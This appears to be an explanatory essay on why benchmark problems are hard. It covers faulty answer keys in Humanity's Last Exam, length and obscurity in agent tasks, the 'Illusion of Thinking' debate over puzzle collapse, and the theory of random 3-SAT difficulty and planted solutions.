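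The exam's organisers replied in a later version of their paper with their own reviews. Experts disagreed with the recorded answer on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues point out that the second figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting dissent. The point is fair, because a single reviewer may not know the paper that settles the matter. But even the lower figure is high for a test on which the best models of the time got most questions wrong. The organisers also announced plans for a version they would keep updating.

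Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba went further and tried to repair the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and internal reviewers weighed the results. In this review, 668 questions passed unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and another group made the final choice, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts couldn't agree or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

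Many of the revised questions had a flaw only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so it would be wrong to call nearly three-quarters of the exam faulty. When the answer itself was flawed, it was usually incorrect, from about 70% of such cases in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the text-only questions whose statement or answer changed, and between 43% and 52% on the repaired versions. They therefore failed the faulty versions 80% to 92% of the time, close to the 100% implied by the assumption that faulty problems always survive the filter. The models still answered about half of the repaired questions incorrectly, so many had been both faulty and hard.

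All seven models also did better on the repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 47% on the repaired questions and 36% overall. This would be expected if wrong keys had let in questions that models could otherwise have answered. But the gap could also have other causes. The reviewers used model answers as evidence, so some of the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The full set also appears to include the uncertain questions, whose remaining faults would lower its average.

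### Whether rankings survive

A builder might reply that none of this matters much, because every model faces the same faulty problems and the best one still comes out on top. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. If a share f of the benchmark is faulty, a model's score is

(1 − f) × (accuracy on sound problems) + f × (pass rate on faulty problems).

When every model has the same pass rate on the faulty problems, those problems add the same amount to each model's score. The ranking doesn't change, but the gaps between models are multiplied by 1 − f, where f is the share of problems that are faulty.

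Faulty problems change the ranking of two models only if the weaker model gains more on them than it loses on the sound problems. Suppose one model's pass rate is 2 percentage points higher than another's on sound problems. If 5% of the benchmark is faulty, the weaker model would need a pass rate 38 points higher than the stronger model's on the faulty problems to catch up, which is unlikely. If 30% is faulty, it would need a lead of less than 5 points on them.

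An advantage of that size is quite possible in coding. A model trained on a project's later code may use the function name a test requires, while an equally good programmer who doesn't know the name fails. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on the problems were more likely to succeed for this reason, and concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

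The seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested ranked in the same order on the original and corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam, except that the corrections broke a tie. The gaps between their scores changed more. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. GPT-5.2 gained more because it scored lower than Gemini on the faulty versions of the repaired questions (14% against 19%) and higher on the repaired versions (52% against 49%). It is unclear why Gemini matched more of the faulty answer keys.

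The reply is therefore reasonable for a benchmark with few faults, wide gaps between models and no sign that some models have seen the answers. It gets weaker as models approach the maximum score, because they then solve nearly all the sound problems and most of the difference between their scores comes from the faulty ones. It also doesn't help anyone who needs to know what a model can do rather than which model is best. OpenAI, for example, uses benchmark results to help decide whether its models are safe to release, and that requires an accurate score as well as a ranking. If strict tests reject a model's correct work, the model will look less capable than it is, even if it ranks first.

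## Problems that are hard because they are obscure or long

A problem can have a correct answer key, a clear statement and a fair checker and still be hard for a shallow reason. One such reason is obscurity, which means that information is missing or misleading. For example, solvers may lack a fact that the author could have supplied in one sentence. Another is bulk, which means that the problem takes so many easy steps that solvers may slip on one of them.

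### Kinds of obscurity

Replacing "ten columns" with "as many columns as a men's field lacrosse team has players on the pitch" makes the domino problem obscure but leaves its answer at 89. A solver who doesn't know that a team has ten players on the pitch can't find the answer, however well they understand recurrences.

A true hint can still mislead. The problem statement might include the fact that the board takes ten dominoes and that each lies flat or stands upright. That suggests 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, but the choices aren't independent, because flat dominoes on this board come in stacked pairs. Irrelevant detail is less misleading, though if the statement also gives each domino's weight as 12 grams, a careless solver may try to use the number. Unfamiliar terms or labels change only the names, as when a writer calls tilings "dimer coverings" or a generator relabels the variables of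 a logic formula.

Withheld facts are harder to judge, because some tasks are meant to test whether the solver can find things out. Bercovich (2026) gives an example in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, an April guideline based on reviewing work on Terminal-Bench. In a task about cleaning up invoices, the task's author plants typing errors in the data and writes a solution that finds them by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. The solution works because the author knows which errors are there, and other equally natural errors would have defeated it. Bercovich recommends that reference solutions first examine the system, with commands that would reveal the fault to anyone, and only then repair it.

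Authors often create obscurity by deletion. Some cut words from a working prompt until the model fails. Others, described in Bercovich's July essay, build a task with an AI and then remove pieces of the solution, with no evidence that anyone could reconstruct them. Deleting even a few words can make the answer key wrong. The full domino problem asks for the number of ways to place dominoes on the board without overlaps and without gaps. If the last three words are deleted, the correct answer rises from 89 to 78,243, because every arrangement from the empty board upwards now counts, but the answer in the key is still 89. A problem with a missing fact is only obscure if solvers can recover the fact, and faulty if nobody can.

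### Extra code that changes nothing

Irrelevant detail and unfamiliar structure can measurably lower models' performance. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents GeneBench, a tool that makes Python programs more complicated without changing what they do. It uses 22 kinds of edit, such as renaming a variable, moving a line into another file or adding a loop. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters programs and keeps the best variants, searches for combinations of edits that raise complexity but leave the code readable. Each new version must still pass the original tests.

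One of the original functions strips some characters from a piece of text and capitalises the last letter. GeneBench's version capitalises the letter in a separate thread, using code from a second file. It also runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers and ignores the result.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on the programs before and after these changes. The models had to predict inputs or outputs, repair bugs, or translate the code into Java. Success rates fell by an average of 35.2% relative to their original values, but the size of the drop varied widely between models.

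| Model | Predicting output, before and after | Translating to Java, before and after | Average relative drop, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B (base) | 32.0% → 20.0% | 4.8% → 0.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% → 84.5% | 73.2% → 41.2% | 21.1% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% → 96.0% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.5% → 97.0% | 89.6% → 72.8% | 7.3% |

The two reasoning models tested, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were almost never misled by the additions when they only had to predict the output. Their performance dropped more on translation, where they had to find Java equivalents for the additions. The number of edits matters as well as their strangeness. A single edit made almost no difference, whereas the full versions combined about eleven edits each.

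Chen and colleagues regard the added complexity as realistic, and they have some evidence. The models' average repair rate was 17.6% on 94 real bugs from SWE-bench, 20.6% on one set of GeneBench programs, and 32.1% on the originals. The first two averages are close, but similar averages can have different causes. Programmers do have to read threads and follow code across files, so it is fair to include both in a test of working with real projects. Including a statistical test that has no bearing on the result is harder to defend.

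### Kinds of bulk

The simplest way to make a task longer is to ask for more of the same. Bercovich's April guideline mentions tasks extended by having the agent extract more images, and tasks that are too wide, with many small deliverables instead of one substantial problem. Other task writers combine several easy tasks into one. If the checker requires every subgoal to be met, an agent that completes 90 and misses 5 scores zero. In the July essay, Bercovich asks whether such a task could consist of only those five, if they are the hard ones.

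Elaborate output formats create what the guideline calls clerical difficulty. When much of the instruction explains how to assemble a complicated data structure, agents tend to fail at assembling it. Bercovich accepts that models should get formats right, but Terminal-Bench is meant to measure something else.

Authors can also make a problem artificially hard by setting tight limits. Halving the time allowed will lower the pass rate without changing the problem. Limits on computing power also make the result depend on the machine, so the same task can pass on one set-up and fail on a nearly identical one. Telling agents about the limit doesn't necessarily help. When Terminal-Bench contributors warned agents that they had ten minutes left, and then five, the agents began to act irrationally.

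Authors can also tighten the threshold for success. In one of Bercovich's own tasks, an agent must install Windows XP inside a virtual machine, and the checker passes it only if the final screen is at least 85% similar to a reference picture. Raising that threshold to 99% might fail more agents without making Windows any harder to install. If agents narrowly miss a numerical target, the July essay recommends looking for a new conceptual challenge in the same field instead of moving the target.

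Some limits do require a new idea. Suppose the domino board has 10¹⁸ columns and a program has one second to find the last nine digits of the count. Applying the recurrence column by column would take far too long, so a solver has to find formulas that jump from width n to width 2n, reaching the answer in about 60 doublings. Cutting the limit to half a second would mostly test the computer's speed.

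Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) combined tedious work with tight limits in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to study how hard people work for pay. The models saw each task as a picture, and any answer that took more than 2,048 tokens (word fragments, including those used for reasoning) or 120 seconds counted as wrong. The models' average accuracy was 100% at adding three small numbers, but 27% at counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits and 37% at copying nine slashes, brackets and spaces.

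Counting zeros takes no insight, so the low average score can't be due to the problem being deep. Models could be misreading the picture, losing count or running out of tokens, and the average doesn't show which. But the best model at this task, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85%.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the answer. The solver then completes k steps correctly with probability pᵏ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 50 steps correctly 61% of the time and 200 steps only 13% of the time, even though no step is hard. By the same formula, a model that gets each of twenty files right 95% of the time delivers an entirely correct set 36% of the time.

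Small gains in reliability therefore look like breakthroughs. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes all 200 steps in 13% of attempts. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step increases that to 82%. If it stays at 99% but notices and repairs half of its errors, it completes them in 37%.

Real errors don't follow this formula exactly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, and found that independent errors fitted the results poorly. In their model, small inaccuracies in how the network directs its attention build up over the length of the task, and an answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With q = 2 and a task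 of length c, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table sets r so that the two formulas agree at 50 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors, 99% per step | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 25 | 78% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 61% |
| 200 | 13% | 6% |

Accumulating noise barely affects accuracy on short tasks, then lowers it sharply as tasks get longer. The formula fitted most of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching methods between lengths, and the formula fitted again when they made it follow one method. A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism. Under either formula, lengthening a benchmark task can take it from nearly always solved to nearly never solved without adding any new idea.

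### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about long problems began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge, and checked every move with a simulator.

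One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the upper n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The method is the same for any number of disks, but five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

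Another puzzle was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models did well on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. Near that point they also began to spend fewer tokens on thinking, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

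Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens a move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could produce. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the test had few trials. The experiment also gave models a score of zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution with the three-seat boat it used.

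In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their main finding because the models already failed at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit. Lawsen had conceded that these failures came before the limit and suggested that the models were shortening their answers even though they had room to continue. But a shortened answer should be correct as far as it goes, and these contained wrong moves. The first error typically came within about 100 moves with ten disks and at around move 40 with eight.

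*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the token explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still struggled with about eight or more disks.

The token limit therefore can't explain most of the Hanoi failures, but occasional errors in individual moves could. If a model got each move right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve six disks 53% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. This looks like a sudden collapse only because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The first error would come at move 100 on average, however long the full solution was. Giving the model the algorithm would help little if its difficulty was in carrying out the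 steps.

Raju and Netrapalli ran a version of this test. They gave the models a rule that fixes every move, and labelled the disks at random so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with length in the way their noise formula predicts.

Shojaee and colleagues had considered a related explanation, that random word choice causes the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 without that randomness, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This shows that the randomness isn't the cause, but a model that always picks its most likely next word can still make mistakes.

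A constant error rate doesn't explain why models produce less reasoning as the puzzles grow. Nor does it easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. It fits the River Crossing results worst. Most models failed from three pairs onwards, yet the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, which a solver with 99% reliability per move would complete about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle were rare in the models' training data, which would mean it is hard partly because it is unfamiliar.

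Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that solution length also predicted difficulty poorly in River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 trips. One pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same round trip. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences work and the solver has to search for one.

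### How newer models fare

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with nine puzzles, each with at least five levels of complexity. They tested six models from 2025, which better models have since overtaken. All six solved the first two levels of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable, while the others often failed from the second level onwards. The level at which models failed had changed, and it differed by puzzle as well as by model. For instance, GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of Hanoi but solved logic puzzles up to the sixth.

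Utsho and colleagues interpret abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching because they expect true algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. But their own analysis of Hanoi uses the formula pᵏ with k = 2ⁿ − 1, which predicts an abrupt collapse for any solver that occasionally slips, even a careful person with a pencil. Their checker also fails any answer with a formatting error, so the scores reflect both planning and clerical accuracy.

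Letting models write code can reduce their failures on long problems. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models a hidden logical rule to reconstruct term by term. At each step the model receives the terms found so far and a new batch of examples. It has to remove the effect of the known terms from every example and then work out the next term.

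The researchers always supplied the earlier terms correctly, so past mistakes couldn't carry over, but the amount of cancelling grew with every term. Without tools, accuracy on the next step collapsed as the list grew, in both small and frontier models. It didn't collapse this way for either kind of model when they could use code, which can do the cancelling in a loop. The models could evidently work out the method but couldn't reliably carry out every step without code.

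### When the labour is the point

Shojaee and colleagues had two reasons for forbidding code. The first is that a teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out, so software that returns the answer would defeat the exercise. The second is that a model that can't carry out a sequence of steps reliably is unlikely to coordinate tools well on harder problems. Koplow and colleagues' results count against the second reason, at least for tasks where a short program can do the repetitive part. The first reason holds if the test is meant to measure unaided execution, but not if it is meant to measure whether a model can find a solution, because a correct program for 15 disks is a solution.

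Sustained execution matters in its own right. An agent that handles a company's accounts has to get the four-hundredth entry right as well as the first, even if each entry is easy. Economists likewise choose tedious tasks to measure effort.

Finding unstated facts can also be a fair test. The instructions for the Windows XP task are short and leave out most of what the agent needs. It has to discover how to install the system unattended, write dozens of settings to suppress every pop-up window, and keep checking the virtual disk to judge when the 30-to-60-minute installation has finished. If one setting is missing, a window appears that waits for a mouse click, and the attempt fails. The work is long, but a capable engineer could find every missing fact from documentation or by experiment. Typing errors that an author privately chose are different, because the instructions give no reason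 to look for those particular errors.

How laborious a task is also depends on the solver. Bercovich notes that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, yet GPT-5 once got stuck in a simple text editor it had opened. Test builders therefore can't rely on human working hours to set the length of an endurance test. It is better to run the same task at several lengths and publish the pass rate for each. A single score at 200 steps can't distinguish a model that never understood the method from one that slips once in a hundred moves, but scores at 5, 50 and 200 steps usually can.

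## Random constraint problems and the density at which they become hard

When a program writes logic puzzles by drawing rules at random, adding rules to a puzzle with a fixed number of unknowns makes it harder at first and then easier, so a longer problem is not always a harder one. For large puzzles, difficulty peaks at nearly the same number of rules per unknown every time.

### A formula with four clauses

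The puzzles are examples of 3-SAT, short for 3-satisfiability. Each unknown is a variable that can be true or false. Each rule is a clause, which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution sets the variables so that every clause comes out true. This formula has four variables and four clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or d) and (not b or not c or d) and (a or not b or not d)

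There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to set the variables. The first clause rules out the two in which a, b and c are all false. Each of the other clauses also rules out two, and no setting breaks more than one clause, so eight solutions remain. One of them makes b true and everything else false. A formula with at least one solution is called satisfiable.

A checker can verify a solution in one pass through the clauses, but finding one may take a long search. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every 3-SAT formula would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. But NP-completeness concerns the worst formulas of each size, and a benchmark builder can't use it to identify those formulas.

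To write a random formula with n variables, a program picks three different variables for each clause and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether to negate it. If it writes m clauses, the constraint density is

α = m/n.

The formula above has density 1. One with 200 variables and 854 clauses has density 4.27.

### The peak in search time

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor asked why programs solve typical examples of NP-complete problems so easily. One of their test problems was graph colouring, which means giving each point of a network one of K colours so that linked points differ. Before searching, they simplified each network. A program can delete any point with fewer than K links, for instance, because a colour will always be left for it. Simplifications like this made every "hard" network they had carefully built by hand trivial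 to colour.

For random networks that remained after the simplification, however, search time rose steeply around the number of links per point at which the chance of a solution fell from almost 1 to almost 0. Cheeseman and colleagues saw similar peaks in the search for routes that visit every point of a network once, and in the travelling salesman problem, where the critical quantity was how much the travel costs varied. They based each estimate of the chance that a colouring exists on only about five networks, and they left out the middle of that transition because it took too long to compute.

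The only way they found to make hard SAT formulas was to translate hard colouring problems into logic. A year later, *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that a program can generate hard formulas directly if it draws them from the right distribution at the right density, and proposed them as a benchmark for SAT programs. Difficulty peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable.

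They used a backtracking search, which gives a variable a trial value, fills in whatever that forces, and returns to an earlier choice when a clause fails. At low density there are so many solutions that the program soon finds one. At high density its trial values lead to contradictions after a few steps, so it can quickly rule out large groups of settings. Near the peak, solutions are rare or absent, but a wrong choice may not produce a contradiction until the program has set most of the variables. Cheeseman and colleagues saw their colouring program backtrack repeatedly, sometimes to its first choice, because near-solutions looked right until they were almost complete. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) plots the same peak for a later solver, MiniSAT, and reports that the language models tested were also least accurate near it.

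The peak describes average difficulty, so a builder can't grade a single formula from its density alone. Gent and Walsh (1994) found regions where SAT problems are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. Formulas at the peak also aren't necessarily the hardest of their size. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, studied an algorithm called PPZ on random formulas with n variables and k literals per clause. At any density, PPZ finds a solution to nearly every satisfiable formula of this kind in about 2^(n(1 − c log k / k)) steps, for some constant c. On certain specially built formulas, it needs about 2^(n(1 − c′/k)) steps, which is far more when k is large.

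Cheeseman and colleagues also conjectured that every NP-complete problem has such a critical value, and that problems with fast methods have none, or have one only at a small fixed size. They reported no such boundary for 2-SAT, which has two literals per clause and can be solved quickly. But Chvátal and Reed proved that 2-SAT has a sharp threshold at exactly one clause per variable, as Gamarnik (2026) notes in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, so an abrupt loss of solutions can occur in an easy problem.

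### Where the solutions run out

A short calculation limits how many clauses a random 3-SAT formula can have before it runs out of solutions. Take any one setting of the variables. A random clause fails under it only if all three coin tosses go the wrong way, which has probability 1/8. The setting therefore satisfies all αn clauses with probability (7/8)^(αn). Since there are 2ⁿ settings, the expected number of solutions is

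2ⁿ (7/8)^(αn) = [2 (7/8)^α]ⁿ.

If the number in square brackets is below 1, the expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chance that a formula has any solution at all can't be larger than the expected number, so it shrinks too. The bracket equals 1 when

α = ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19.

Mathematicians call this the first-moment bound, because "first moment" is another name for an average. The bound is higher than the density at which solutions actually disappear because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions can keep the average high. At density 5, a formula with 1,000 variables has more than 100 billion solutions on average, but nearly all such formulas have none. If one formula in ten billion had 10²¹ solutions and the rest had none, the average would be 100 billion.

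Solutions occur in large groups like this because a formula with one solution usually has many others close by. A satisfied clause has seven possible patterns of true and false literals, and three of them have exactly one true literal. Only clauses with one of those three patterns depend on a single variable. At density 5, an average of about 5 × 3/7 = 2.1 clauses depend on each variable alone. The number varies because the clauses are random, and about e^(−2.1), or 12%, of variables have no such clauses. Changing the value of any one of those variables gives another solution.

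Mathematicians have spent decades lowering the upper bound on the satisfiability threshold. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, traces the bound from 5.191 to 4.506 and 4.4898, then proves that random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost certainly unsatisfiable when the number of variables is large. The cavity method, a calculation technique from statistical physics, predicts a threshold of about 4.267. By analysing search algorithms, researchers have shown that formulas are almost certainly satisfiable up to 3.52 clauses per variable, which leaves a gap between the proved lower bound and the predicted threshold.

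Until 2026, nobody had proved that a fixed threshold exists for 3-SAT. Ehud Friedgut had shown that the drop becomes abrupt for large n, but the density at which it happens might have kept changing as n grew. According to Gamarnik, Gaia Carenini ruled this out for all clause lengths of three or more, and OpenAI's model found another proof shortly afterwards. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (2026) notes that Carenini's proof doesn't identify the threshold's value.

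### Why search stalls

One reason the drop is so abrupt is that variables lose their freedom. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution. Suppose a satisfiable formula has n variables, f of them frozen, and a program adds a random clause. The new clause removes the last solutions only if all three of its variables are frozen and all three literals have the wrong sign. Gamarnik gives the probability as

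(f / 2n)³.

If a tenth of the variables are frozen, the chance that one more random clause makes the formula unsatisfiable is 1 in 8,000. If half are frozen, the chance is 1 in 64, so on average the formula becomes unsatisfiable within 64 more clauses, whether it has a thousand variables or a million. A large fraction of the variables therefore becomes frozen only just before the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

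Frozen variables also make early choices risky. If half the variables are frozen and a backtracking program guesses the values of ten variables, each guess has a 1 in 4 chance of giving a frozen variable the wrong value. All ten guesses are compatible with a solution only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). After a wrong guess, no setting of the remaining variables gives a solution, but the program may have to explore a huge number of settings to rule them all out.

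Physicists use a similar idea at lower densities, where the solutions as a whole still vary widely. They picture the solutions as split into clusters. Moving between solutions within a cluster takes changes to only a few variables at a time, but moving to another cluster means changing a large share of them at once. A variable may be frozen within one cluster but not across all of them. Local search programs start from a complete setting and change one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses, so they easily get stuck at settings that break only a few clauses but are far from any solution.

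*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) describes clustering as only a hypothetical explanation of why algorithms struggle. A related property, the overlap gap, can be used to prove that some algorithms fail. The overlap of two settings is the share of variables on which they agree. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) defines the gap with two numbers, ν₁ < ν₂, such that any two sufficiently good solutions have an overlap of at most ν₁ or at least ν₂, even if they solve different problems in the same family.

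This gap blocks programs whose answers change only slightly when the input changes slightly. Suppose the gap runs from 0.6 to 0.9, and we run such a program on a random formula, then replace the clauses one by one, rerunning the program each time, until the formula is entirely new. The last answer agrees with the first on about half the variables, because the two formulas are unrelated. The overlap with the first answer therefore falls from 1 to about 0.5 in small steps, so at some point it must lie between 0.6 and 0.9. No two good solutions have such an overlap, so at least one of the program's answers must be bad.

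Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, calls the algorithms covered by this argument input-stable. The argument gives an exact limit for the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a sparse random network so that no two are linked. Algorithms that decide whether to include each point by looking only at its surroundings can find sets up to about half the largest possible size. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* recounts that an early proof ruled out doing better than about 85% of the best with such algorithms, and a later one lowered the limit to one half.

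### Equations that defeat search but not algebra

It would be easy to conclude that problems with clustered solutions are simply hard. Random XOR equations are a counterexample. XOR, written ⊕, is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, so a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 1 means that an odd number of the three variables equal 1. Here is a small system:

a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 1
a ⊕ b ⊕ d = 0
b ⊕ c ⊕ d = 1

It has two solutions, 1001 and 0010 (in the order a, b, c, d), which differ in three of the four places. Such a wide gap is typical, because changing one variable in a solution makes every equation that contains it false until you change another variable in that equation. The second change then makes other equations false, and so on. In a large random system with enough equations, the changes spread to a large share of the variables, so the solutions form widely separated clusters and local search gets stuck, as in 3-SAT.

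But anyone who has learned to solve simultaneous equations can solve this one by hand. Adding the first two equations cancels a and b and leaves c ⊕ d = 1. Substituting that into the third gives b = 0, and the first then becomes a ⊕ c = 1. Choosing a value for c determines the rest. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes roughly n³ steps for n equations in n variables. For 1,000 variables, that is about a billion simple steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

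Elimination isn't input-stable, because changing the right-hand side of one equation can change a large part of the answer. The overlap gap therefore doesn't rule it out. Elimination also never moves from one near-solution to another, so the gaps between them don't stop it.

An XOR equation is also easy to disguise as part of an ordinary 3-SAT formula. It forbids four of the eight settings of its three variables, so a program can rewrite it as four 3-SAT clauses. A solver that only searches might never finish, but one that detects the matching groups of four clauses can recover the equations and solve them.

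Hardness is therefore relative to a class of methods. If a benchmark builder reports that every search program failed on a problem, a student who has taken linear algebra might still solve it. Noticing the hidden equations takes a real idea the first time, but a solver that has seen the trick can apply it routinely to later problems of the same kind.

### Proofs that a formula has no solution

Above the threshold, a random problem almost always has no solution, and a solver needs a proof to establish this. Most SAT programs rely, in effect, on a rule called resolution. The rule derives (b or c) from (a or b) and (not a or c), because b must hold if a is false and c must hold if a is true. If repeated use of the rule produces both x and not x, the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, (a or b) and (a or not b) give a, while (not a or b) and (not a or not b) give not a, so those four clauses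 can't all be true.

When a backtracking program fails on an unsatisfiable formula, the record of its search can serve as a resolution proof of about the same length. So if every resolution proof of a formula is long, every run of such a program on it is also long, however cleverly the program chooses the next variable. In *Random 3-CNF formulas are hard for k-DNF resolution up to k = O(√log n)*, Carenini (2026) proves that random 3-SAT formulas need exponentially long proofs at every constant density above the first-moment bound of 5.19. The result covers ordinary resolution and a stronger version in which each line can combine small groups of literals with "and". Some of the bounds still hold when the number of clauses grows faster than the number of variables.

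This is consistent with the experiments. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes their curves as falling quickly to low complexity above the threshold, but those curves compare formulas of the same size, while Carenini's result is about what happens as formulas grow. Suppose a search takes 2^(n/20) steps at the threshold and 2^(n/100) at density 10. With 200 variables, it takes about 1,000 steps at the threshold and 4 at density 10, so the denser formula looks trivial. But the denser formula takes about a million steps with 2,000 variables, and 2¹⁰⁰ with 10,000.

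Carenini's bounds apply to particular kinds of proof, not to every possible algorithm. Vyas and Williams describe a broader conjecture by Uriel Feige that no efficient method can recognise most unsatisfiable random formulas without ever rejecting a satisfiable one. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and an unexpected method sometimes exists, as it does for the XOR equations.

Unsatisfiable formulas also have a drawback as test problems, because a solver can guess the answer, "no solution", without doing any work. A test builder can ask for a proof, but it may be too long to write down.

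### Starting from the answer

A builder who wants the solver to produce a solution needs satisfiable formulas. Near the threshold, a generator could write random formulas and throw away the unsatisfiable ones, but it would have to solve each formula to know which to keep. The alternative is to plant a solution. The program first picks a secret setting of the variables, then writes random clauses and keeps only those that the secret setting makes true. This costs almost nothing, and the answer is certain to be correct. (The checker should accept any setting that satisfies every clause, since others may exist.)

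Planting a solution this simply reveals it. Of the eight possible patterns of true and false literals in a clause, the program rejects only the one where all three are false. Each literal is true in four of the seven remaining patterns, or 57% of the time. So if a variable appears more often without "not" than with it, it is probably true in the secret setting. At density 4.27, each variable appears about 13 times, and guessing its value from the majority is right about 70% of the time. At density 50, with about 150 appearances, the guess is right about 96% of the time, and a solver can then repair the few mistakes. Vyas and Williams cite fast algorithms with proven guarantees for planted formulas of high enough density, which for 3-SAT means at least about 21 clauses per variable.

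The builder can change the rule for keeping clauses so that counting no longer helps, but each change has its own weakness.

| The program keeps a clause if the secret setting makes | How often a given literal is true | What a solver can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| at least one literal true | 57% | the more common sign of each variable |
| one or two literals true | 50% | pairs of literals, which differ two-thirds of the time |
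| one or three literals true | 50% | an XOR equation in every clause |

Under the last rule, neither single literals nor pairs of them carry any information about the answer, but every clause has an odd number of true literals. If the program writes (a or not b or c), anyone who knows the rule can infer that a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 0. With enough clauses, Gaussian elimination finds the answer. A formula can therefore pass every simple statistical check and still be easy for someone who knows how the generator works.

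Near the threshold, careful planting needn't make the problem much easier. Cheeseman and colleagues found the same peak in search time when they used only networks built to contain a solution. Vyas and Williams give a reduction for large k showing that an algorithm that solved planted formulas quickly at densities near the threshold and above would also speed up the search for solutions to ordinary random formulas that happen to be satisfiable.

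### Gauss's teacher

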